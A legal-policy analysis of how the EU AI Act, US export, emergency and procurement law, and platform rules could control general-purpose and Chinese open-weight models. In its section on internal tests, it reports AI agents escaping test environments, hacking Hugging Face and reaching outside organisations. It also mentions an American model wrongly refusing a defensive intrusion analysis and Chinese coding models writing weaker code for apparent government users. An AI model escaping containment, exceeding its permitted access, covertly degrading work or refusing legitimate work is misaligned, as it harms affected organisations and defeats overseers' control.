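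The exemption makes enforcement harder because the Commission may have no representative in the Union to contact if a foreign developer of a small open model ignores the copyright rules.

Open weights also let other people change the model. Under the guidelines, someone who does this becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training computation, which for the Hangzhou model would be 10²⁶ operations. Removing a model's safety training takes a tiny fraction of that computation.

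Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that removing the safeguards had significantly changed the systemic risk. But the Commission's FAQ gives that figure as the point at which a modifier becomes a provider, so a person who relied on the FAQ could fairly object to a fine.

### From a request for information to a fine

CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions are not enough.

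The Commission's first formal power, under Article 91, is to require documents and information. It used this power in August 2026, when it wrote to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about safety, security and training (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). It can fine a company for refusing or giving a misleading answer, even if the company has broken no other rule.

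Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself to judge compliance when the documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risk. An alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can prompt such an investigation. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, officials must give the provider their legal basis, their reasons and a deadline.

The final procedural rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let officials ask for the source code, the weights, the servers that host the model and everything else that the provider's own employees can access. Officials can also make the provider switch off any logging that would show it what they are testing. The Commission may appoint outside experts, but it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider in at least the previous 12 months.

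Before August, the Commission relied on providers to give access voluntarily. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. Article 92 now obliges the company to provide access, but it does not let European officials enter a data centre in Oregon.

American law could also make it harder for a company to comply. If the Commerce Department repeated its June order while the Commission was demanding access to the same model, the company would need an American licence to comply and would risk a European fine if it did not comply.

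Officials can download the weights of an open-weight model, but they would still need to use Article 92 to get the training code, the company's internal tests or a version of the model from before safety training.

The strongest powers are in *Article 93*, which lets the European Commission request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are called requests, Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that does not take the measure. The Commission had not publicly announced any Article 93 measure by 6 December 2026.

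Article 93 sets a stricter condition for demanding a safety repair than for demanding a model's withdrawal. The Commission can request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the duties of all providers, but this kind of request does not cover Article 55, which contains the safety duties for models with systemic risk. To demand a safety repair, the Commission must therefore first evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern". For withdrawal, Article 93 requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A court would be unlikely to accept weaker evidence for withdrawing a model than for repairing it, so a careful Commission would evaluate the model in both cases.

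The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their behaviour. Anthropic's promises to the American government in June were not legally binding.

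Fines under Article 101 can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed 9 billion euros. For a start-up with an annual turnover of 10 million euros, the maximum would be 15 million euros, though the fine must be proportionate.

### Hearings and courts

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The draft rules had allowed as few as 14 days, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The provider can see the documents behind the findings, but only its outside lawyers and experts may see most confidential material. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts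 that period, up to a limit of ten years, and it stops running while a case is before the Court of Justice.

Article 94 gives providers further rights, taken from the EU's general law on product checks. The Commission must give the provider reasons for a measure and normally at least ten working days to respond before taking it. The provider can then challenge the measure in the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts in Luxembourg, and appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. But bringing a case does not suspend the measure, so a provider that wants to keep its model on sale in the meantime must ask for a separate order and show that waiting for the judgment would cause it serious and irreparable harm.

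In urgent cases, Article 5 of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including an order to keep a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and evidence that on its face shows an infringement.

A provider could challenge the Commission's legal authority to order interim measures. The AI Act's chapter on supervising these models does not mention them. It authorises the Commission to lay down "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines, and a court might find that an emergency ban goes beyond such arrangements. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the implementing regulation only adds a quicker procedure. It could also cite *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission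 could order interim measures in competition cases although the legislation did not mention them. That precedent makes the Commission's position defensible, but the provider of a major model would certainly challenge a ban.

### What would it mean to recall a downloaded model?

The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots. A withdrawal is any measure meant to stop a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. A recall is any measure meant to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. Article 93 applies both terms to "the model" without redefining them. A court would probably adapt the existing definitions, with results like those in the table.

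| Measure | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Offer the model only to approved customers in the Union | Require approval before a download from the developer's page |
| Withdrawal | Accept no new customers in the Union | Delete the download page or block visitors from the Union |
| Recall | Cut off existing customers in the Union | Ask known users to stop running the model and delete it |
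| What stays in use | Nothing, unless somebody has stolen the weights | Copies that people keep and copies on other sites |

The words "aims to" matter because a developer cannot call back downloaded copies. They require the provider to try, but do not make it responsible for every copy that survives.

Besides issuing a press release, a developer making a serious attempt could publish the digital fingerprints of the model's files, so that other sites can recognise copies, and stop providing updates and technical help. It could also try to end the licence, but this would often fail. The Apache licence, under which many developers release models, is expressly irrevocable, and the MIT licence contains no procedure for ending it.

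Article 93 also applies only to providers. A business that runs its own copy of a model without modifying it much is not the model's provider, so the Commission cannot use Article 93 to make the business delete that copy. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex (2026), doubts that a market restriction would matter if the model remained available online. He is largely right about open weights, but Article 93 expressly provides for restricting models, contrary to his claim that the AI Office has no power to do so.

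The Commission would achieve far more by acting before the provider uploads the model, but it would have difficulty finding an infringement at that stage because most of the provider's duties have not begun. One possible infringement is failing to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk, since that duty can arise during training. A developer that had notified on time would be harder to stop.

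### Are internal tests outside the Act?

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were unreleased models that had left their test environment. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. Both developers can argue that the AI Act did not apply to these tests.

Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model is placed on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception. These exceptions are meant to let developers experiment without first preparing a product for sale. Read literally, they would also exclude some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

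The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. His reading of the law's purpose is sensible, but the text is difficult to read that way. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary test of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. A developer whose model escapes has not set up such a test and can point out that it was trying to contain the model.

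The Commission has also told MLex that internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market. Its guidelines count use in internal processes that are essential for serving customers or that affect the rights of people in the Union. An unreleased model that writes the code for a company's public products could meet the first condition. A model undergoing a hacking test serves no customer, so the Commission would have to show that the test affected the rights of people in the Union, perhaps because the model accessed their private data. Even then, the developer could argue that the Act defines placing a model on the market as supplying it to others, which the developer had not done.

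The Commission has a better argument if the provider has already released another version of the model. The guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run, the main stage of training, as the same model, and they start that model's life at the beginning of the run. The Commission could therefore argue that a test of an unreleased version from the same run does not take place "before" the model's market placement. The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, so a badly contained test could breach that duty.

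This argument would not cover a model from a new training run that the company has never sold. The Act could apply to such a model once it was released, and the Commission could then ask how the company had assessed its risks during development. But if the company decided after a dangerous test not to release the model, the exclusion would probably exempt the test from the Act. Other laws, such as those against computer crime, would still apply.

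Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain its interpretation soon. He told MLex that the Commission's promise to assess each incident separately does not give companies enough legal certainty, and that the Act would need amending if the exclusion covered models that escape.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

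By 31 July, Commission officials were already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, according to Reuters (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said on 14 October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

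On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected EU-based organisations. People familiar with the matter said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment even though they happened during internal research. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

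The dates also make it harder to fine the companies. Providers' duties began in August 2025 for new models, but the power to fine them began only on 2 August 2026, after both incidents. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the law was broken, and the companies could argue that no fine applied in July. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that their risk assessments or containment were still inadequate after 2 August. It anticipated this approach in its guidelines, where it promised fines for providers that are not fully compliant "on that date".

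Another hacking incident involving OpenAI's models, which came to light around the start of September, may be more useful to the Commission. The target was a German website, so the link to the Union is clear. If the attack took place after 2 August, OpenAI could not use the argument about dates either.

The companies may prefer to settle. If they promised stronger containment and outside checks, the Commission could make those commitments binding under Article 93 and get safer tests within months rather than after years in court. But then no judge would decide how far the research exclusion extends, and the next developer whose model escaped could raise the same defence.

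## Can a government keep a foreign model out of its market?

The European Union can order a foreign company to withdraw a model from its market. American officials who wanted to keep out a Chinese model in July 2026 had no such power and had to look for one in older laws on exports, national emergencies, supply chains and imports.

The model was Kimi K3, made by Moonshot AI in Beijing. Moonshot announced it on 16 July and put the weights online on 27 July (Sharma, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, 2026). According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, scored near the top of industry benchmarks and costs far less than comparable American models.

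American officials accused Moonshot of distilling its K3 model from the answers of Anthropic's Fable 5. "Open source is not open season on American IP," said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Moonshot denied the accusation, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought the timing made it unlikely to be true. Because of the June suspension, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for less than three weeks before Moonshot announced K3. The Information reported that the Commerce Department was also investigating whether Moonshot had obtained advanced American chips.

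On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that a ban was again under discussion. Officials had dropped four earlier plans in 2025, including an executive order that would have made American hosts of Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches. On 24 July, the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, publicly defended open models (Notebookcheck).

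### Would a ban make Americans safer?

In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party set out the case for excluding Chinese models. They compare the models with Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. The committees expect models to be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without telling customers where it came from.

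The committees also fear dependence. They argue that Chinese developers are selling at a loss with state support, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. A company with its own copy of K3 can keep running it whatever Moonshot does, so the main risk is needing the next version. The think tank CNAS (2026) adds that Chinese models could carry security weaknesses into foreign systems even without any action by Beijing. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton found that Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government, though it had no proof that anyone had intended this (Open Source For You).

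The committees' most alarming evidence is about hacking. In September, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release in April. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. In South Korea, an attacker using a DeepSeek model broke into several of the largest banks.

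Keeping Chinese models off the American market would do little to reduce that danger, because an attacker abroad can still download them. It could also hurt defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with an American closed model, but the model's safeguards wrongly flagged the request as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face did the work with Zhipu's GLM 5.2 instead, running it on its own machines.

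The industry's main objections are about cost and competition. Chinese services can cost around $0.18 per million tokens (the word fragments used to price AI services), compared with about $4 for comparable American models, according to Open Source For You. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter asking the government to preserve access to open models (TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026)). The letter had 179 signatories, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. David Sacks had written that the leading closed labs wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. OpenAI's signature counts against that claim, at least as a description of its public position. Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive opposed a blanket ban and favoured controls based on a model's abilities and the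 risk of misuse.

A rule based on testing would fit that position. Just Security proposes that the government test every sufficiently capable model, American or Chinese, and admit only those that pass. The Commerce Department could probably do the testing. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that Commerce's AI centre tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in 2025. The results then sat unused for months because Commerce's leaders could not decide what to do with them.

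### The Entity List

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies and people that the department considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to send them goods, software or technology subject to the Export Administration Regulations normally needs a licence. A listing restricts what a company such as Moonshot can receive from Americans, whereas a download moves software from Moonshot to Americans. Axios therefore gets the direction of the control wrong when it says a listing "would effectively cut off U.S. access without a license".

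A developer can be on the US Commerce Department's Entity List while Americans remain able to use its models. Commerce added Zhipu to the list in January 2025, and eighteen months later Hugging Face, an American company, could still download and run Zhipu's GLM 5.2.

Listing Moonshot would have some effect on its American customers. Users of its hosted service send it prompts, and a prompt containing an unpublished chip design could be an export that needs a licence. A company that runs K3 on its own machines sends Moonshot nothing. Many businesses would probably avoid a listed supplier anyway, out of caution or because their own customers object.

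Commerce could also try a separate export rule, General Prohibition Ten, which forbids people to buy or use an item they know was exported illegally. In May 2025 the department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could break this rule. If Moonshot trained K3 on smuggled Nvidia chips, however, the chips were the item exported illegally. The weights are a different item, and they fell outside the regulations once Moonshot published them.

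The administration has been reluctant to use the list even for its ordinary purpose. In June, Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that an interagency panel had approved listing these companies, but the administration was delaying the listings to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, Uren thought new listings of Chinese technology companies seemed certain. By mid-October, the government had not listed any Chinese developer of open-weight models over distillation, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

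### Emergency powers and the TikTok orders

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) allows the President to prohibit imports and many other dealings in foreign property once he has declared an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. But Congress excluded some subjects from this power. Under the informational-materials exception, the President may not restrict, directly or indirectly, the import of "information or informational materials", whatever their format.

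President Trump ran into that exception in August 2020, when he used IEEPA against TikTok. *Restricting TikTok (Part I)* (2023), a Congressional Research Service summary for members of Congress, describes what followed. The Commerce Department prohibited American companies from carrying TikTok in an app store or hosting it on the internet. TikTok sued, as did a group of its users. The government argued that it had restricted only dealings between businesses and left users free to exchange videos.

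Both courts rejected that argument because the restrictions would in effect have banned TikTok. They issued preliminary injunctions, which blocked enforcement while the cases continued. Both judges relied on the informational-materials exception, and the judge in TikTok's own case also relied on an exception for personal communications that transfer nothing of value. President Biden withdrew the order in June 2021, and the parties dropped the cases before any appeal court ruled. The decisions are therefore persuasive but do not bind other judges.

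The exception probably protects the import of weights that Moonshot has already published, though it is not certain that model weights are "informational materials". The statute's examples include films, photographs and news feeds, which people watch or read, and the government could argue that weights are closer to a machine. But the examples also include CD-ROMs, which often carried software, and the statute protects "information", a broader word than "speech". A judge who thought that weights expressed nothing could still accept that a file of numbers is information.

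The exception gives less protection to Moonshot's hosted service. The Treasury's sanctions rules apply it only to material that already exists when the parties make their deal. K3's weights meet that condition, but Moonshot's servers generate each answer only after a customer asks for it. The President could therefore have a reasonable case for forbidding Americans to buy access from Moonshot, even if he could not forbid them from downloading the weights.

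### Is a free download a transaction?

Moonshot charges nothing for the file, but that is a weak argument that the President has no transaction to prohibit under IEEPA. The statute covers the acquisition, use and importation of property as well as "transactions", and none of those words requires a payment.

The harder requirement is that a foreign country or national have "any interest" in the property. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered this requirement for software that anyone could use. The Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency. Part of the service consisted of programs on a public blockchain that nobody, including their authors, could change, remove or stop others from using. The court held that these programs were not property because nobody could own them.

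An American with a copy of K3 could make a similar argument, since Moonshot cannot take the copy back. The comparison is imperfect because Moonshot may own a copyright in the weights and could sue a business that broke the licence, while the developers of the Tornado Cash programs had no comparable right. If courts followed this reasoning, a restrictive licence would help the government by giving the developer a continuing interest, and a developer that gave up all its rights would leave the President with less power over its model.

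### What the tariff ruling adds

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise the President to impose tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The decision probably rules out using the Act to tax Chinese models until they cost as much as American ones. It leaves the power to ban imports in place, because the Act expressly mentions prohibiting imports but not tariffs.

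A company could still borrow the major questions argument from that litigation. American businesses have built Chinese models into many products, so a court might want clearer authority from Congress before allowing a sudden ban. The government would answer that presidents have for decades used IEEPA to forbid dealings with foreign companies, but none used it for tariffs before 2025.

Courts also ask whether a measure is connected to the emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for the President to Impose Tariffs* (2025) explains that judges rarely question the declaration of an emergency but do examine the action taken in response. If the President declared an emergency over the copying of American models, he could connect a ban on K3 to it with evidence that K3 was distilled from them, but he would struggle to do the same for an old Chinese translation model that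 nobody accuses of copying.

### Supply-chain rules and the Kaspersky ban

The most promising existing rules are in Part 791 of the Commerce Department's regulations, which cover information and communications technology from countries the government calls foreign adversaries, including China. *15 C.F.R. § 791.1* lets the department prohibit the "acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in, or use" of such technology if it poses an undue or unacceptable risk. Unlike the Entity List, these rules directly cover what Americans install and use. Commerce must first issue an initial determination and let the companies respond or offer safeguards.

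On 20 June 2024, Commerce used them for the first time to ban a company's products, those of the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. Antivirus programs have deep access to a computer and receive constant updates, and Commerce feared that the Russian government could exploit both. It barred Kaspersky from selling to new American customers after 20 July and from sending updates to existing ones after 29 September. It also prohibited other companies from reselling the software in the United States or building it into their own products.

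Commerce urged Kaspersky's customers to switch, but said that people and businesses who kept using the software would face no legal penalty and would bear the risk themselves. On the same day it put three Kaspersky companies on the Entity List. The separate ban would have been unnecessary if a listing could keep foreign software out of the country.

A ban like the one on Kaspersky would work less well against K3. Antivirus software quickly loses its value without updates, so the Kaspersky ban made old copies useless even though their owners could legally keep them. A downloaded model would still work just as well a year later. Commerce could still forbid American cloud companies and software firms to supply K3, much as it stopped resellers of Kaspersky. That would remove the model from many commercial products, but a business could still run its own copy.

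The word "use" in the rules would also allow Commerce to prohibit private use. But the rules depend largely on IEEPA, so the Congressional Research Service thought in 2023 that they were probably subject to the same exceptions that defeated the TikTok order. Kaspersky closed its American business in the summer of 2024, and no court appears to have decided whether the exceptions protect software. The rules also require a foreign interest in the property, so the argument from the Tornado Cash case would come up again.

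Commerce has also treated open-source software more leniently before. Its January 2025 rule on internet-connected cars, issued under Part 791, bans certain Chinese and Russian software but generally exempts open-source software whose complete source code people can read and modify. K3 would not qualify, because nobody can read weights as source code. Still, a company could ask why Commerce allows free Chinese code in a car's communication system but not free Chinese weights in a customer-service chatbot. The department's best answer would be that experts can inspect source code for hidden functions but have no reliable way to do this with weights.

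Congress could remove the exceptions by passing a new law, as it did for TikTok in 2024. The TikTok law doesn't cover K3 because, apart from naming TikTok and its owner, it applies only to apps that let users see other users' content, which neither a chatbot nor a file of weights normally does.

### Can the trade commission exclude a download?

Just Security suggests that American companies could instead complain to the International Trade Commission if they believe a Chinese developer copied their models. The commission investigates unfair practices in imports, including the theft of trade secrets. It can order customs officers to stop infringing goods at the border and order companies to stop selling those already in the country.

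The obstacle is *ClearCorrect v. ITC*, which the Federal Circuit decided in 2015. ClearCorrect made clear plastic aligners for straightening teeth. Its American business sent scans of patients' teeth to Pakistan, where technicians made digital models of each stage of treatment and sent the files over the internet to Texas. There the company 3D-printed models of the teeth and used them to make the aligners. A competitor complained that this infringed its patents, and the commission ordered ClearCorrect to stop importing the files.

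The appeals court overturned the order by two votes to one. The trade statute gives the commission power over "articles" that infringe, and the majority held that articles are material things, not electronic transmissions. The dissenting judge thought Congress had meant the law to cover new forms of trade as they arose. The majority's reading still binds the commission, so it could not exclude a copy of K3 that an American downloads from a foreign server.

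It might be able to exclude a physical product that contains the weights, such as a server or a robot. The American company would still have to prove a violation. Distillation usually breaks a developer's terms of service, but it is less clear that answers sold to a customer are trade secrets.

Senator Josh Hawley's proposal would avoid the dispute over "articles". In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model, he introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. Starting 180 days after enactment, it would prohibit importing AI "technology or intellectual property" developed or produced in China. Those words clearly include intangible things, and IEEPA's exceptions would not apply because the bill would be a new statute.

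Hawley's bill bans importing, so it would not cover a company in Ohio that downloads K3 from a server in Virginia where somebody has already put it. The Atlantic Council raises similar questions about bans in general, such as how to treat an American company running Chinese software on local servers, or a modified version hosted in Europe. The bill would settle some of these questions incidentally, based on where the file had been. It would also have to survive the free-speech challenge that Americans could bring as recipients of the model.

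### What the government buys for itself

The government's legal position is much stronger when it refuses to use a model in its own work. It needs no power over Moonshot or private users, because it is choosing its own suppliers.

In 2017, years before the commercial ban, Congress prohibited federal agencies from using Kaspersky's products. Kaspersky argued that this was an unconstitutional bill of attainder, meaning a law that punishes a named party without trial. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the argument in 2018, holding that Congress had a legitimate interest in protecting government computers and that losing one group of customers was not a punishment in the constitutional sense.

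Several American governments have adopted such bans for AI. Texas prohibited DeepSeek on state devices in January 2025, and New York followed in February. The defence authorisation act for 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and restricts contractors' use of it on Pentagon work.

Congress is considering broader bans. The China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October 2026, would extend a ban to the whole federal government and to software built on Chinese models. CTB with Zhou Zhou also describe section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027, which would ban models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba and others at the Pentagon, along with models substantially derived from theirs, including by distillation.

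Rules on derived models could affect many American companies. The coding company Cursor built Composer 2 on an earlier Kimi model, according to Slashdot. Under the Senate's definition, the Pentagon would probably have to treat Composer 2 as Chinese. A contractor would need to know which models underlie every AI product its programmers use, and suppliers do not always disclose this. The House committees want companies to keep an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Because most American power companies are private, the infrastructure ban would go beyond procurement and need its own statutory basis.

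### What Washington had adopted by December 2026

As of early December 2026, no federal law or order prohibited ordinary American companies from using Chinese models. The table shows how far each measure had progressed.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Entity List, Zhipu | Listed since January 2025 |
| Entity List, DeepSeek | Panel approved a listing; the administration had not acted |
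| Entity List, Moonshot | No listing; Commerce had opened an investigation into chips |
| IEEPA order against Chinese models | None |
| Part 791 ban on Chinese models | None; officials dropped a draft in 2025 |
| Pentagon ban on DeepSeek | Law since December 2025 |
| Wider Pentagon ban, section 1651 | In the Senate's defence bill for 2027 |
| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced in October 2026 |
| Senator Hawley's import ban | Introduced in January 2025 |
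| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Proposed in the House |

The last of these would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that copy American models and consider using the Entity List and IEEPA against them, as Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) reported in April. Representative Bill Huizenga offered it as an amendment to a larger bill in June (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Any pending bill that Congress does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

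Officials have also used persuasion. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory about Chinese AI companies, a step the administration had rejected a year earlier. An advisory has no legal force, but a bank that ignores one may have to explain itself to its regulators and insurers after a breach, which gives it a reason to choose another model. One person familiar with the government's discussions described this kind of pressure to Axios as "slower and more durable" than a ban.

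### Italy's order against DeepSeek

Other governments have avoided some of these difficulties by acting on the service through which people use a model. On 28 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two Chinese companies behind it what personal data they collected, why, and where they stored it. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.

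Two days later the Garante ordered them to immediately stop processing Italian users' data. It acted mainly under Article 58 of the GDPR, which lets a national authority limit or ban processing, temporarily or permanently. Under Article 3, the GDPR applied to the companies even though they had no Italian office, because they offered their service to people in the Union. The Garante based its order on the companies' handling of data and their unsatisfactory answers, and did not have to show that the model was dangerous.

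The order had limited practical effect. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores the day before, though people who had installed it could often keep using it. Italians could also still download DeepSeek's weights, because running the model on a home computer sends no data to China. The order therefore removed the data risk for people who switched to a local copy, but left the model itself available.

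South Korea got more cooperation. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there in February 2025, after the privacy regulator raised similar concerns, and resumed them in April with a revised privacy policy. The company wanted to keep its Korean users, which gave the regulator leverage. A regulator has much less leverage over a developer that earns nothing from the country and has merely posted a file.

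The United States has no general federal privacy law that would support an order like Italy's. Its closest equivalent is a Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, that restricts transfers of large amounts of sensitive personal data to Chinese companies. The rule could stop a hospital group from sending thousands of patients' records to Moonshot's servers, but it would not stop the group from analysing those records with K3 on its own machines.

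### China's rules on public AI services

China controls its market by requiring approval before a service opens to the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, sound or video to people in mainland China, including providers based abroad. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China reviews chatbots before release, and it had approved 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025.

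The assessment is largely about political content. A technical standard from February 2024 required developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. They had to test the model on a random sample of at least 1,000 of these, and at least 90 per cent of its answers had to be acceptable. The listed risks included challenges to the socialist system and threats to national unity, as well as discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of privacy. An American developer could pass only by building a version of its model that censored its answers. Just Security cites China's practice as a reason Beijing could hardly object to American testing, although the American tests it proposes would look for abilities such as hacking.

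Under the same standard, companies that built a public service on someone else's model had to use one filed with the authorities. This kept foreign open-weight models out of public chatbots without forbidding anyone to download them. If a foreign service breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the Cyberspace Administration ask other agencies to take technical measures against it, which can mean blocking it at China's national firewall.

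The measures do not apply to companies and research institutes that use generative AI without offering it to the public. An engineering firm in Shenzhen may therefore run Meta's Llama on its own servers to help its staff write code, without an assessment or a filing. Before offering the same model to the public as a chatbot, it has to go through the approval process.

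## Which intermediaries and transactions can be reached when the developer cannot?

A Chinese developer with no office or money in the United States can ignore an order from Washington. But the people who use its model usually depend on other companies to host the weights, rent out computers to run them, distribute an app or process card payments. At least one of these companies often has staff and bank accounts in the country that wants to control the model.

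Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints", meaning stages of supply that users cannot easily go around. Download sites are poor chokepoints because almost any server can store a file. Advanced chips are a better candidate because only a few companies can make them. Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods, which also suggests that chips are the better target.

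### Removing a model from a download site in Europe

Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 models that generate text, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out what such a site must do about illegal files. It applies to any host that serves people in the Union, wherever the company has its headquarters.

Under Article 6, a host is not liable for a file that a user uploaded until it knows the file is illegal, and then it must act quickly. Article 16 requires the host to let anyone report a file. The report must give the file's exact address and explain why it is illegal. If the host removes the file, it must normally tell the uploader why under Article 17.

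The illegality of a model trained to produce images of child abuse would be easy to see. It would be harder to see if the developer in Hangzhou uploaded its model without the summary of training data that the AI Act requires. The DSA treats information as illegal if it breaks the law "in itself or in relation to an activity", so the weights could qualify because the developer supplied them unlawfully. But a report gives the host knowledge only if a diligent company could see the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". Hugging Face would have to work out whether the upload was a commercial supply to the Union market. Even specialists could dispute that, so Hugging Face could probably leave the model up.

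A host's position would change if the Commission ordered the developer to withdraw the model under Article 93 of the AI Act. The order would bind only the developer, but a host that received a copy of the order could hardly claim afterwards that it did not know.

Courts and national authorities can also order a host to remove content. Article 9 of the DSA sets out what such an order must contain, including its legal basis and the territory it covers, but the power to issue it must come from another law. One candidate is the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which lets national authorities require a website to take down content that refers to a dangerous product if nothing else would remove a serious risk. The AI Act extends this regulation to AI systems, such as finished chatbots. An authority that used it against model weights alone would have to persuade a court that the file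 was an AI system, or at least part of the offer of one.

### Can Americans sue the host?

American officials have no general power to order a website to delete a model. Congress has imposed narrower duties. For example, the Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without consent, but it does not cover the model that made them.

A government can also put pressure on hosts by making them liable for harm, but in the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is an obstacle. It forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If an American hospital downloaded a Chinese model from Hugging Face and sued the site after an attacker exploited a hidden flaw in the model, Hugging Face would answer that the developer provided the file. In 2019 the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted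 a similar defence from Armslist, a website for gun advertisements. A man whom a court had barred from owning guns had found a pistol through the site and used it to kill his wife and two other people.

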